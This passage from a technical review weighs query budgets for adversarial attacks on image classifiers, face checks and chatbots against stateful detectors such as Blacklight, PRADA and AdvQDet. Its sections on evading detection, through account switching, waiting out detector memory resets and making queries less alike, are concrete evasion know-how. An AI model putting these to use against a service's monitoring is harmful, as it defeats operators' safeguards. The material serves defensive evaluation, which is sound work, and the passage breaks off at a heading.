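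NIST's July 2025 authentication guidelines, SP 800-63B-4, limit failed attempts at face recognition. The general rule for biometrics allows five consecutive failures before delays begin and 50 in all. The limits rise to 10 and 100 if the system can detect presentation attacks, meaning photographs, masks or screens held up to the camera. NIST requires such detection for faces, so the higher limits apply to a compliant face check. After the tenth failure the system must wait at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and after the hundredth it must disable the face check. An attacker can therefore make 100 attempts in a little over 45 minutes, though agencies may set lower limits.

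The count covers consecutive failures, so a successful login resets it. NIST permits biometrics only in combination with a physical authenticator, such as the user's phone, so the number of attempts depends on how the attacker gained access to that device. A thief who has taken the phone gets 100 attempts, because the owner can no longer log in and reset the count. Malicious software on a phone that the owner still uses could make up to 99 attempts between logins, or almost 700 a week if the owner logs in once a day. To avoid the delays, which the owner might notice, the attacker would have to stop at nine attempts between logins, or 63 a week.

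NIST illustrates its general limit on login attempts, which is also 100, with a six-digit code, which an attacker has a 0.01% chance of guessing in 100 tries. For faces, NIST requires that a stranger who makes no special effort match at most once in 10,000 attempts, which gives about a 1% chance over 100 attempts if each is independent. Neither calculation covers an attacker who learns from each refusal. But a face check gives only a yes or no, and the attacker has to match one particular person, which makes this a targeted hard-label attack, the most demanding kind. Query attacks also depend on small, exact changes to pixel values, so the attacker would have to bypass the camera and feed the image directly into the software. NIST advises verifiers to check the integrity of the sensor and the device, which makes such injection easier to detect.

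A sensible test would use 100 queries for the stolen phone and 700 for the compromised one. It should also include images prepared on another face-recognition model, since an attacker with a good substitute model may need only a few of the 100 queries.

If an app runs the model on the device without contacting a server, only computing time limits the number of queries an attacker can make. At 20 milliseconds per image, 10,000 queries take a little over three minutes and a million take about five and a half hours. An attacker who extracts the weights can use the gradient and doesn't need queries. The defender should assume the attacker can make unlimited queries and test with white-box attacks, which NIST's taxonomy recommends for judging a system against the worst case.

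Secure hardware can change this if it both hides the weights and limits attempts, as the face check on a phone does. NIST prefers face comparison on the device because a central system is open to attacks on a larger scale. But if the hardware hides the weights without limiting attempts, the attacker loses access to the gradient but can still run a query attack of any length.

| Deployment | What sets the limit | Budget for one image |
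|---|---|---|
| Photo moderation, one account | Closure after 10 blocked uploads | 13 to 39 queries |
| Photo moderation, ten accounts | The same | 130 to 390 queries, 100 of them blocked |
| Face check, stolen phone | 100 consecutive failures | 100 queries |
| Face check, compromised phone still in use | Owner's daily login resets the count | 63 to about 700 queries a week |
| Model on a device, no attempt counter | Computing time | Unlimited |

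## How much an attack achieves with 50, 300 or 10,000 queries

The example budgets in the last section range from 13 queries to several hundred. How much an attacker can do with them depends on how fast S(B), the share of images on which an attack succeeds within B queries, rises with B. On undefended classifiers it now rises steeply. If any wrong label counts as success and the perturbation limit is generous, an attacker can achieve with 300 queries most of what 10,000 would allow.

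Liu and colleagues tested their hard-label attack, DPAttack, and several older ones against ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet photographs, changing no pixel value by more than 0.05. The table gives the percentage of photographs on which each attack succeeded.

| Attack | 10 queries | 50 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 0 | 6 | 15 | 20 | 20.5 | 21 |
| RayS | 2 | 16.5 | 25 | 54 | 89.5 | 100 |
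| ADBA | 0 | 22.5 | 49.5 | 79.5 | 93.5 | 100 |
| DPAttack, fixed version | 37 | 51.5 | 62 | 83.5 | 95.5 | 100 |
| DPAttack, adaptive version | – | 55 | 66 | 83.5 | 97.5 | 100 |

The two versions of DPAttack differ only in the size of the blocks into which they divide the photograph. The fixed version uses the size that did best on average across the budgets, an advantage because that size was known only from the results. The adaptive version chooses a size for each photograph, which takes about 15 queries, so it can't finish within ten.

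Cutting the budget from 5,000 queries to 300 would protect about one photograph in six from DPAttack, and cutting it to 50 would protect just under half. The choice of test attack matters most when the budget is small. At 50 queries, the adaptive version's success rate is 32.5 percentage points higher than ADBA's. At 300, the difference is 4 points, or eight photographs, which could be chance. With 200 photographs, a success rate of 55% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

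The HopSkipJump row needs more caution. On CIFAR-10, the attack's inventors reported about 70% success with 1,000 queries, but Liu and colleagues measured 47% and 49.5% with the same number of queries and a looser limit. The networks differ, but the attack's settings may also have been unsuitable. Its success rate on ResNet-50 falls from 20% at 300 queries to 16.5% at 400, which can't happen within a single run. The points probably come from separate runs, because Liu and colleagues adjusted the attack's batch size to help it at small budgets.

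### Why an average query count misleads

Averaging queries over successful attacks alone can make an attack that usually fails look efficient. In the ResNet-50 test, with a cap of 300 queries, Bounce, another hard-label attack, succeeded on 21% of the photographs and DPAttack on 83.5%. Yet Bounce's successes took fewer queries, with a median of 6 and a mean of 54, compared with 22 and 66 for DPAttack.

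A fairer figure includes the queries that the attacker wasted on failures. Let m be the mean number of queries per success and S the success rate with a cap of B. If every failure uses up the whole cap, the cost of one success is

m + B · (1 − S)/S.

That comes to about 1,180 queries for Bounce and 125 for DPAttack.

The mean also depends on where the tester stops. The next table applies the formula to the adaptive version of DPAttack.

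| Cap per photograph | Success rate | Mean over successes | Queries per success, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55% | 23 | 64 |
| 100 | 66% | 31 | 83 |
| 300 | 83.5% | 66 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 97.5% | 131 | 157 |
| 5,000 | 100% | 180 | 180 |

A paper could report an average of 23 queries or 180 for the same attack on the same network, depending on the query cap. A higher cap raises the average because it includes harder photographs.

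The last column matters if the attacker has many photographs and needs only some of them to work. Giving up after 50 queries and moving on to the next photograph takes about a third as many queries per success as persisting to the end. With the fixed version and a cap of ten queries per photograph, the figure falls to about 23 queries per success, so a budget of 300 would produce around 13 adversarial images. An attacker who needs one particular photograph can't save queries this way.

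A few hard images can account for most of the mean query count even when nearly every attack succeeds. Krone and colleagues ran Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a cap of 10,000 queries. Against Inception-v3, the median was 31 queries and the mean 221. The hardest 5% of photographs averaged 2,779, so they accounted for roughly three-fifths of all the queries. Another attack, RIBA, needed 2,069 on its own hardest 5%. Square Attack succeeds more often at very small budgets and RIBA does better on the hardest photographs, so a defender has to compare them at the query budget that matters.

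The number of queries also depends on whether a paper counts images or batches. RIBA can send several candidate images in one batch before it uses the answers. In a test on CIFAR-10, batches of eight reduced the average from 107 separate calls to 24, although 24 batches can contain up to 192 images. A service that counts requests rather than images would underestimate this attack's activity.

### How DPAttack saves queries

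Like RayS and ADBA, DPAttack searches for a pattern d of pluses and minuses, one for each colour value in the photograph x, and adds it to x at strength r. g(d) is the smallest strength at which x + r·d gets a wrong label. The attack succeeds once it finds a pattern with g(d) no larger than the perturbation limit. It can save queries by starting with a pattern that has a small g(d), or by reducing g(d) faster.

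ADBA starts with a plus everywhere, which only brightens the whole picture, and networks are robust to that. On ResNet-50 the median g(d) was 0.339 for this pattern, or about 86 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, and 0.069 for DPAttack's first pattern, or about 18 steps. The limit is 0.05, so for a typical photograph ADBA has to reduce the strength by 85% and DPAttack by a little over a quarter.

DPAttack gets its first pattern from the photograph itself, without any queries, in four steps:

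1. It divides the photograph into small square blocks, as the JPEG format does, and describes each block as a mix of coarse and fine detail.
2. For each level of detail, it measures how much the strength varies from block to block.
3. It generates random noise with the same mix.
4. It keeps only the sign of the noise at each point, which gives a pattern of pluses and minuses.

Liu and colleagues argue that the pattern works because networks are most sensitive to the levels of detail at which photographs vary most. Their measurements support this well for the transformer ViT-B-32, where the correlation between the two was 0.81 to 0.93. The pattern also works well on ResNet-50, but there the correlation was above 0.9 in the two colour channels and only 0.03 in the brightness channel, so the explanation is incomplete.

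The attack then refines the pattern from coarse to fine. It flips the signs in a large area, keeps the change if g(d) falls, and moves on to smaller areas. RayS and ADBA divide the picture at fixed positions, so one area often contains some values that should flip and others that shouldn't. When the attack flips them together, the gains and losses cancel out. DPAttack divides the picture along the edges of its own starting pattern and treats each unbroken run of pluses or minuses as a unit. An ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 colour values but only 6,000 to 20,000 such runs, depending on the block size.

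The new start and the new search help much more together than separately. With 500 queries against ViT-B-32, ADBA's original start and search succeeded on 75.5% of photographs. Replacing only the start raised this to 77%. Replacing only the search changed nothing, because ADBA's start is a pattern of pluses, which has no edges to follow. Replacing both raised the success rate to 85.5%. At very small budgets, though, nearly all of the success must come from the starting pattern. The fixed version succeeded on 20.5% of the ResNet-50 photographs within five queries, which is too few for much of a search.

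### Other networks and commercial services

ResNet-50 dates from 2015, and several newer designs resist attacks with small query budgets better. The table shows the attack success rates for other networks under the same limit of 0.05.

| Network | ADBA, 50 queries | DPAttack (adaptive), 50 | ADBA, 500 queries | DPAttack (adaptive), 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet-X-8GF | 20.5% | 65% | 88% | 91% |
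| Inception-v3 | 14.5% | 48.5% | 85% | 87% |
| ViT-B-32 | 17% | 30% | 75.5% | 84.5% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 4.5% | 18.5% | 72.5% | 68% |
| SwinV2-T | 10.5% | 18.5% | 52% | 67.5% |
| DeiT-B | 4.5% | 18.5% | 49.5% | 62% |
| CLIP (ViT-H-14) | 7.5% | 39.5% | 49.5% | 67.5% |

With no defence, the success rate at 50 queries varies between networks from 18.5% to 65%, so an operator can't use a published curve for one network as an estimate for another. DPAttack isn't always the most successful attack. At 500 queries on ConvNeXt, ADBA did slightly better than DPAttack's adaptive version.

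CLIP is a large model that matches pictures with descriptions and can classify objects without training on those classes. Liu and colleagues tested it on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The adaptive version succeeded on 50% of images with 100 queries, 78.5% with 1,000, 92.5% with 6,000 and 98% with 15,000. A cap of a few hundred queries would therefore protect far more images on this model than on ResNet-50.

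Hiding the scores seems to hinder the attacker only a little on some networks. Against Inception-v3, Square Attack succeeded on half the photographs within about 31 queries when it had access to the scores. With only the top label, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% within 50 queries under the same limit. The two teams used different photographs, so the comparison is rough.

Liu and colleagues also tested four commercial labelling services. The table gives the success rate, followed by the mean number of queries over the successful attacks.

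| Service | ADBA, limit 0.05 | DPAttack (adaptive), limit 0.05 | DPAttack (adaptive), limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83%, 105 queries | 100%, 20 queries | 100%, 16 queries |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53%, 28 queries | 100%, 19 queries | 100%, 16 queries |
| Tencent | 33%, 26 queries | 75%, 20 queries | 97%, 16 queries |
| Baidu | 65%, 26 queries | 90%, 20 queries | 99%, 16 queries |

The adaptive version normally spends about 15 queries choosing its block size, so many of these attacks must have succeeded almost immediately afterwards. The attacks needed fewer queries against the services than against ResNet-50, possibly because labelling services use thousands of overlapping labels. The top label may change from one reasonable description to another, which is not a serious error.

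Liu and colleagues used ordinary paid accounts and kept the request rate low to avoid disrupting the four services. The results show that the models behind these services are easy to fool with few queries. It is unknown whether any of the services ran a detector, so the results don't establish that a monitored service would fail to detect the attack.

### Smaller limits and chosen labels

All of these figures depend on the perturbation limit. Liu and colleagues' limit of 0.05, about 13/255, is more than three times the 4/255 that RobustBench, a public ranking of hardened models, uses for ImageNet. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) criticise research on black-box attacks for relying on large limits, small networks and undefended targets, and argue that conclusions from such tests often fail under stricter conditions.

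Liu and colleagues' results, also on ResNet-50, give some idea of how a smaller limit affects attacks. Their L2 limit of 5 allows a change of about 3.3 steps per colour value when spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Attack and limit | 100 queries | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPAttack (adaptive), L-infinity 0.05 | 66% | 92% | 97.5% | 100% |
| DPAttack (adaptive), L2 limit of 5 | 18% | 32% | 44.5% | 63.5% |
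| SurFree, L2 limit of 5 | 8.5% | 18% | 26% | 52% |

DPAttack achieved less with 5,000 queries under the L2 limit than with 100 under the looser one. It was built for L-infinity limits, which may account for part of the drop, but SurFree was built for L2 and did worse. On this evidence, an attacker with 300 queries who has to keep the change very small would fail on most photographs, even against an undefended model. Loosening the limit from 0.03 to 0.10 also raised DPAttack's success rate on an adversarially trained network from 27% to 86.5%.

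A small limit on changes to the picture is realistic when a person will look at it and must not notice anything. But someone who wants to get a forbidden photograph past an automatic filter may not care about visible noise, as long as the content remains recognisable. The defender should base the limit on who will see the picture after the model does.

The attacker's goal matters as much. ImageNet has more than 100 classes for dog breeds alone, so an untargeted attack on a photograph of a dog often needs only a small change to the image. A yes-or-no filter has only one wrong answer, and reaching it may take a much larger change. After 200 queries, RayS could fool ResNet-50 on about half the photographs with changes of at most 13/255. Against the commercial nudity detector that Debenedetti and colleagues attacked, it needed 225 queries to succeed on half the photographs, with changes of up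 to 32/255.

A targeted attack on a classifier with many classes is harder still. Liu and colleagues report no targeted results, explaining that each target class occupies a narrower region with a more sharply curved boundary, and that their starting pattern carries no information about where the shapes of the target class should go. A random change that stops a picture being classified as "tiger cat" is very unlikely to make it "grand piano". For attackers without a model of their own, the best guide is still the older targeted tests, which took thousands of queries. 300 queries are therefore probably too few for most targeted attacks of this kind, although nobody seems to have published a curve of success rate against queries for a recent one.

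### Attacks that need almost no queries

An attacker who has a good model of their own is in a very different position. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, a 2023 survey by Suya and colleagues, sorts attackers by whether they can send queries and learn from the answers, how detailed those answers are, and how much useful data they already have, which can matter more than the other two factors.

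Djilani and colleagues tested 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet with the strict limit of 4/255. LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, succeeded on 87% of images against an undefended network, but on only 2% against a hardened model from 2020. The 87% is higher than DPAttack's success rate after 300 queries on ResNet-50, although LGV's limit was less than a third of DPAttack's. LGV reaches this rate by preparing each image on a set of slightly different versions of the attacker's own network, so that the image depends less on the quirks of any one version.

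Transfer also makes targeted attacks possible with few queries. VISTA, the attack on chatbots in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, changes a picture until eight openly available image encoders produce similar outputs for it and a chosen target picture. The table compares VISTA with three earlier attacks on the same 100 pairs of pictures, with a limit of 16/255.

| Attack | Queries to the target | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
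|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 0 | 5% | 31% | 8% |
| M-Attack | 0 | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | 0 | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| VISTA, using another model | 0 | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA, querying the target | 121 | 97% | 85% | 70% |

The version that queries the target uses one of its 121 queries to ask for a description of the original picture. For the other 120, it covers part of the picture with a grey square, at 40 different positions, and asks three questions about each result. The answers show the attacker which parts of the picture the chatbot relies on, and the attacker concentrates the changes there. Unlike Square Attack and DPAttack, this version never sends a trial version of the adversarial image.

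The small gain from these queries is also uncertain. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the 95% confidence intervals for the success rate are 54% to 73% without queries and 60% to 78% with them, so the real gain could be close to zero. The choice of method made far more difference, since VISTA without queries succeeded more than three times as often as FOA-Attack on the same model.

The success rates are lower under stricter conditions. At a limit of 4/255, the querying version succeeded on 26% of pairs against GPT-5, 11% against Gemini-3.5-Flash and 1% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The definition of success is also lenient, because an attack counts if the chatbot's description scores at least 0.3 out of 1 for similarity to a description of the target picture. Three human judges mostly agreed with these verdicts, but raising the threshold to 0.7 cuts the rates at the original limit from 97% to 45% for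 GPT-5, from 85% to 40% for Gemini and from 70% to 11% for Claude. A loose match might be enough for an attacker who only needs to hide what a picture shows, but not for one who needs a specific false description.

Other attacks prepare images on the attacker's own models and use a handful of queries to adjust them to the target. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* introduces BASES, which uses each answer from the target to decide how much weight to give each of the attacker's models when preparing the next image. Three queries were enough on average because each one tests a complete new image rather than one small step. TREMBA trains a generator of adversarial patterns on the attacker's own model, then searches over the generator's inputs. These are far fewer than the image's pixels, so the search on the target is shorter.

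The attacker can also try transfer first and fall back on an ordinary query attack. If a share p of the prepared images work at once, and the query attack succeeds on a share S of the rest, the combined success rate is

p + (1 − p) · S.

Suppose 40% of the images transfer and the query attack succeeds on 55% of the others within 50 queries. The attacker then succeeds on 73% of all images, and needs only one query for more than half of those. The real figure would probably be lower, because an image that resists transfer may also resist the query attack. To measure it, a defender has to run both attacks in sequence on the same images.

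## How many queries a detector needs before it acts

DPAttack fools an undefended ResNet-50 on about half of the test photographs within 50 queries, so a stateful detector has to act well before the fiftieth query to make much difference. Some detectors can act on the second query, while others need more than a hundred. How soon a detector acts depends mainly on whether it reacts to one close match or waits for a pattern across many queries.

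### Detectors that wait for a pattern

Stateful Detection, from 2019, keeps a separate history for each account. It handles each new picture in three steps:

1. A neural network, the similarity encoder, turns the picture into a short list of numbers. Chen and colleagues trained it to give a photograph and a slightly rotated or shifted copy almost the same list, and to give unrelated photographs very different ones.
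2. The detector finds the k pictures in the account's history with the most similar lists, and averages their distances from the new picture.
3. If the average falls below a threshold, the detector flags the account. The service then cancels the account, and the detector clears its history.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures would trigger it if a customer sent them all in random order.

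The choice of k determines how soon the detector can act. At the usual setting of 50, it needs 50 earlier pictures to average over, so it can't flag anything before the 51st query. When Li and colleagues tested it against eight attacks on CIFAR-10, it took 52 to 54 queries to detect them. A smaller k would let it act sooner but also make it more sensitive to the few near-duplicates an ordinary customer might upload.

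Chen and colleagues also suggest that the service wait for a random number of further queries before banning the account, so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered the ban. Against a 50-query attack, any such delay gives the attacker extra answers that may be enough to finish the attack.

PRADA was designed to catch people who copy a model by querying it, but it also detects attacks that search for adversarial images. It measures the distances between the images an account has sent. For ordinary customers, these distances roughly follow a bell curve, and PRADA flags an account whose distances don't. It can't judge the shape of a distribution from a few queries, and in the same tests it needed 111 to 115 queries to flag an attack.

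GWAD examines the changes between queries rather than the pictures themselves. *Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) defines the change at query i as δᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁. The detector computes the cosine of the angle between δᵢ₋₁ and δᵢ, which is 1 when two successive changes point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

Ordinary pictures give widely scattered values, whereas an attack that estimates gradients gives nearly the same value again and again. HopSkipJump, for example, sends x + u₁, x + u₂ and x + u₃, where each u is a random change of the same length. The two successive changes are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular, so the only product that matters is that of u₂ with −u₂. Each change has length √2·|u|, so the cosine is

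−|u|² / (√2·|u| × √2·|u|) = −1/2.

Park and colleagues found a strong peak at −0.5 for HopSkipJump. NES, another attack that estimates gradients, adds each random change and then subtracts it. For NES, the same calculation gives −1/√2, or about −0.707, and the measured peak was there too.

GWAD collects the latest 256 cosines in a histogram, and a small neural network classifies the histogram's shape as ordinary use or one of six known attacks. Each cosine needs three successive queries, so filling the histogram takes 258 queries. Park and colleagues report that GWAD detected more than 99% of attack queries, but they measured this at random points in long attacks, so the result is of little use for estimating how soon GWAD would flag an attack that has just begun.

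GWAD could probably flag a new attack after about 100 queries. This is a rough estimate from another of their tests, which mixed attack queries with ordinary pictures. GWAD still detected the attacks perfectly when 40% of the queries belonged to the attack, which corresponds to roughly 100 of the 256 values. When a third did, or roughly 85 values, it detected about 80% of the attacks.

The basic version of GWAD also has to monitor each account separately. It detected almost nothing when ordinary pictures outnumbered attack queries by ten to one, and other customers' pictures would have the same effect if a busy service monitored all accounts together. Park and colleagues restored detection to above 99% by adding a filter that sends the detector only pictures resembling a recent one.

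### Detectors that compare all accounts

Blacklight keeps a single store of fingerprints for all accounts. It makes and compares a fingerprint as follows:

1. It adds a secret random pattern to the picture and rounds the pixel values to six coarse levels, which removes most tiny changes.
2. It arranges the values in one long row and cuts the row into overlapping strips, each 20 values long for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and gives 3,053 strips.
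3. It computes a hash of each strip, which is a number that looks random but is always the same for the same strip.
4. It keeps the top 50 hashes in numerical order as the fingerprint.
5. It flags the picture if more than 25 of these hashes match those of any single stored fingerprint.

Nearly identical pictures share most of their strips, and so most of their fingerprint, while two different photographs of the same cat normally share very little. Blacklight needs only one match, so it can act on the second query. In Li and colleagues' tests, it usually did so against NES, whose queries differ only slightly even at the start of an attack.

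Blacklight took 5 to 7 queries to detect HopSkipJump, which starts with a binary search between two very different pictures. Each step is half as long as the one before, so by the seventh query the step is less than 1% of the original gap, and Blacklight's rounding hides most of the change. The Boundary Attack closes in on the original more slowly, and took an average of 18 to 42 queries to detect.

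Comparing each picture with those from all other users is practical only if it is fast. With a million stored CIFAR-10 pictures, Blacklight took 4 to 8 milliseconds per query. When Li and colleagues put all the queries into one history, Stateful Detection took 12 seconds and PRADA took 3.4 seconds. A shared history also makes PRADA less accurate, because one new picture hardly changes the distribution of distances among a million.

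AdvQDet also reacts to a single match, but compares pictures by their content. It uses CLIP's image encoder, tuned on pairs of copies of the same photograph that had been altered by either ordinary changes, such as cropping, or adversarial ones. The encoder describes each picture with 512 numbers, and the detector flags a new picture if its similarity to any stored one exceeds 0.9, or 0.95 for small images. The service then repeats the answer it gave for the matching picture, so an attacker who started from a tiger cat keeps getting "tiger cat".

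*AdvQDet* reports that, across seven attacks and five datasets, its detector caught an attack after an average of 2.66 queries. The average for Square Attack was 2.0 on every dataset, and the slowest case averaged 4.8. Most of the attacks began by sending the unaltered photograph, which gave the detector something to match straight away. An attacker who already knows the photograph's label can skip that query, which would probably delay detection by one query.

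Query Provenance Analysis also pools queries from all accounts, but waits for a group of related queries before it acts. It links each new picture to the most similar earlier one if the two are more alike than 90% of the pairs compared in a starting set of ordinary pictures. The links from an attack form a growing tree, with clusters of queries around each trial picture and a path from one trial picture to the next. The detector adds up the similarities of the links in each group and uses a statistical test to find groups with unusually high totals. A neural network then checks whether the group is shaped like an attack.

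The detector examines only groups of more than 15 pictures, because smaller ones don't show a clear shape. An attack that ends within 15 queries will therefore normally escape. *Query Provenance Analysis* reports an average of 20.2 queries to detection over six attacks and four datasets. Most of the averages for individual attacks and datasets lie between 17.7 and 23.4, but the average for SurFree on CIFAR-10 was 45.2. Without a defence, SurFree needed an average of 167 queries to succeed on that dataset, so more than a quarter of a typical attack was complete before detection.

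### Detection times compared with a small budget

The last column of the table shows how many photographs DPAttack would already have succeeded on by the time each detector acts. It uses Liu and colleagues' results for the fixed version of the attack on an undefended ResNet-50, and assumes each detector reacts to DPAttack as quickly as it did to the attacks in its own tests.

| Detector | What it watches | Queries to first detection | Photographs already fooled |
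|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQDet | All accounts | 2 to 5 | Up to 20.5% |
| Blacklight | All accounts | 2 to 8; Boundary Attack 18 to 42 | Up to 37% at 8 queries |
| Query Provenance Analysis | All accounts | 17.7 to 23.4; SurFree on CIFAR-10 45.2 | 37% to 51.5% |
| Stateful Detection | One account | 52 to 54 | About 52% |
| PRADA | One account | 111 to 115 | At least 62% |
| GWAD | One account | About 100 (estimate); 258 for a full history | 62% to 83.5% |

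Blacklight's introduction gives 2 to 9 queries for attacks other than the Boundary Attack, but the highest average in its results is 8.

No detector in the table needs more than 300 queries to act, although filling GWAD's history takes almost that many. An attacker with a budget of 300 queries could use about a sixth of them before Stateful Detection acts and more than a third before PRADA does. AdvQDet, Blacklight and Query Provenance Analysis would act less than halfway through a 50-query attack, except in slow cases such as SurFree on CIFAR-10.

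The detection times in the table's last column probably make the detectors look better than they are, because they come from attacks that send nearly identical queries. A detector may take much longer to flag less similar ones, or miss them altogether, as Blacklight did with DPAttack's.

The reported number of queries before detection varies widely between papers, even for the same detector, attack and dataset. Li and colleagues found that Blacklight took 42 queries to detect the Boundary Attack on ImageNet, while *Query Provenance Analysis* reports 9.4 and *AdvQDet* reports 238. Li and colleagues ran a targeted attack and *Query Provenance Analysis* an untargeted one, and attack settings such as the step size probably account for some of the difference.

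Detection speed also varied widely around the average of 238 queries. Blacklight caught 19% of those attacks within five queries, so it must have needed many more on some of the others. When the attacker has only a few hundred queries, the whole spread therefore matters, especially the share of attacks flagged within that budget. *AdvQDet* reports that its own detector flags 97% of attacks within three queries and 99% within five, compared with 49% and 50% for Blacklight, averaged over all attacks and datasets. Blacklight's figures are low mainly because it needs about seven to eleven queries to flag HopSkipJump and similar attacks, which is still early in a 300-query attack.

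### Detecting an attack and stopping it

A detector can flag every attack without stopping any of them. In Li and colleagues' example, the attacker keeps changing accounts. Stateful Detection flags each account after about 50 queries, but the next account starts with an empty history and the attacker continues from the best image so far. As a result, the service refuses only six of the 328 queries.

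The share of queries a detector refuses depends on how many it lets through before each ban. One that lets through 52 refuses one in 53, or 1.9%. PRADA lets through 111, so it refuses 0.9%. Li and colleagues measured refusal rates of 1.0% to 2.1% for Stateful Detection and 0.8% to 0.9% for PRADA. When the attacker could change accounts, all eight attacks succeeded on 85% to 100% of images, as often as they did with no defence.

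Bans do hinder an attacker if accounts are hard to get. Chen and colleagues designed Stateful Detection for services where each account requires something like a credit card, a phone number or a fee, and they measure its strength by the number of accounts an attack uses up. The attack in the example used seven. But an attacker who knows roughly when the ban comes can avoid it by switching accounts before then.

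Opening a new account doesn't help an attacker if the defence rejects queries across all accounts. Blacklight refuses a picture that closely resembles one sent earlier from another account, so the attacker learns nothing about the model from it. Blacklight flagged at least 96.8% of the queries in every attack Li and colleagues ran except the Boundary Attack. When it refused the flagged queries, no attack, including the Boundary Attack, succeeded within 100,000 queries.

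Blacklight flagged only 64% of the Boundary Attack's queries on CIFAR-10, yet the attack never succeeded, even when Li and colleagues extended it to a million queries. If Blacklight flagged the same share throughout 100,000 queries, the attacker would have received about 36,000 answers, almost six times the 6,082 that the attack needed on average without a defence. Those answers were probably the less useful ones, because the attack has to finish with small steps near the original photograph, and those steps produce the close copies that Blacklight refuses.

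Other tests of Blacklight were less reassuring. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Blacklight first flagged SurFree on ImageNet after 7.7 queries, but it flagged only 5% of that attack's queries overall, and only 3% of the Boundary Attack's. At 5%, an attacker who sends 300 queries gets about 285 answers despite the early detection. The paper's own detector took 18.4 queries to detect SurFree, but then flagged 99% of the attack's queries.

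*Query Provenance Analysis* nevertheless states that Blacklight reduced the success of these ordinary attacks to zero. The attack programs possibly weren't written to handle refusals, so a few at critical moments were enough to make them fail. In *AdvQDet*'s tests, however, the Boundary Attack beat Blacklight on 4% of ImageNet pictures, 3% of pet photographs and 15% of flower photographs. To judge a detector against an attacker with few queries, we therefore need to know both the time to first detection and the share of later queries that the detector refuses.

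### Waiting for the detector to forget

An attacker who stops at the first refusal can continue once the detector has cleared its memory. Suppose the detector does this every R days and answers d queries of an attack before it blocks the rest. An attack that needs Q answers then takes about

T = R · Q / d days.

The estimate of 333 days in *Query Provenance Analysis* comes from this calculation, with R equal to 1. The six attacks in the tests needed an average of 6,721 queries without a defence, and the detector let through an average of 20.2 (d). With the same d, an attack that needs 300 answers takes 15 days. If Square Attack on ImageNet needs 300 answers, it takes 17 days, because d is 17.8.

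The 333-day estimate depends heavily on the slowest attacks. It is based on an average of 6,721 queries across 24 combinations of attack and dataset, one of which, NES on the handwritten digits of MNIST, needed 49,570. The formula gives very different results for individual combinations.

| Attack and dataset | Answers needed (Q) | Answers per day (d) | Days, rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree, CIFAR-10 | 167 | 45.2 | 4 |
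| SurFree, CelebA-HQ (faces) | 191 | 18.2 | 11 |
| Square Attack, ImageNet | 346 | 17.8 | 20 |
| HopSkipJump, ImageNet (targeted) | 13,237 | 17.7 | 748 |
| NES, MNIST (targeted) | 49,570 | 20.3 | 2,442 |

The untargeted attacks in the first three rows would take less than three weeks, and an attacker can wait that long if the image stays useful for months.

The formula assumes that d is the same after every reset. This is plausible for Query Provenance Analysis, which must collect more than 15 related pictures each time before it can act, but wrong for Blacklight. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump made about seven queries before the first detection, so the formula would predict 160 days for the 1,121 queries the attack needed, but Li and colleagues found that it took 1,092 days.

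The difference arises because HopSkipJump's first few queries are unusually varied, whereas almost every later query closely resembles the next. After a reset, the detector answers one query, then flags the second as a copy and refuses it. For the Boundary Attack, the count fell from 25 queries before the first detection to 2.7 answers per reset. A defender who uses the time to first detection in the formula will therefore underestimate how long Blacklight can delay an attack. At one answer per day, 300 answers take about ten months, compared with 15 days for Query Provenance Analysis.

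Several other assumptions affect the result:

- The attacker loses nothing by being refused. If the service also closes the account, each reset may cost an account as well as a day.
- The model stays the same while the attacker waits. An update could move the decision boundary and waste some of the earlier answers.
- Every answer is useful. If only half are, the attack takes twice as long.
- The attacker can tell when the detector has cleared its memory. With AdvQDet this is harder, because the service returns an old answer instead of a refusal.

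The formula gives the time to attack one picture, but an attacker can work on several at once. Queries about a cat don't resemble queries about a lorry, so the attacker can get d answers for each. At 20 answers a day for each picture, a hundred attacks that need 300 answers each would all finish in about 15 days, unless the service also limits the total number of queries.

The timing of resets matters when an attack needs only a few of them. If the detector resets at midnight, an attacker who gets 18 answers just before midnight and 18 more just after has 36 within minutes. An attack that needs 40 answers would then take only a little over a day. A detector can prevent this by deleting each query 24 hours after it arrives instead of clearing everything at once. The attacker would still get about 18 answers per day.

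The delay grows in proportion to how long the detector keeps queries. With a memory of 30 days instead of one, Query Provenance Analysis would stretch a 300-answer attack from 15 days to more than 14 months. Blacklight's fingerprints take about 2 gigabytes per million queries, so a service that receives a million pictures a day would need about 60 gigabytes for 30 days. Li and colleagues cite 300 million pictures a day for Facebook, which would need about 18 terabytes for the same period. A larger store also gives ordinary pictures more chances to match a stored query by accident.

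## What happens when attack queries are made less alike

An attacker who suspects that a service compares queries can make them less alike. Testing such attacks helps show whether detectors fail because there are too few queries or because the queries are no longer similar.

As Ali and colleagues point out, only the finished adversarial image has to stay close to the original, so the attacker is free to send very different pictures before it. Two pictures can also look the same to a person while sharing few of the hashes that the Blacklight defence compares. When Li and colleagues built Blacklight, they argued that the limit on the finished image makes similar queries unavoidable. In the ImageNet attacks they recorded, successive queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than two ordinary photographs.

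### Blacklight against attacks of at most 100 queries

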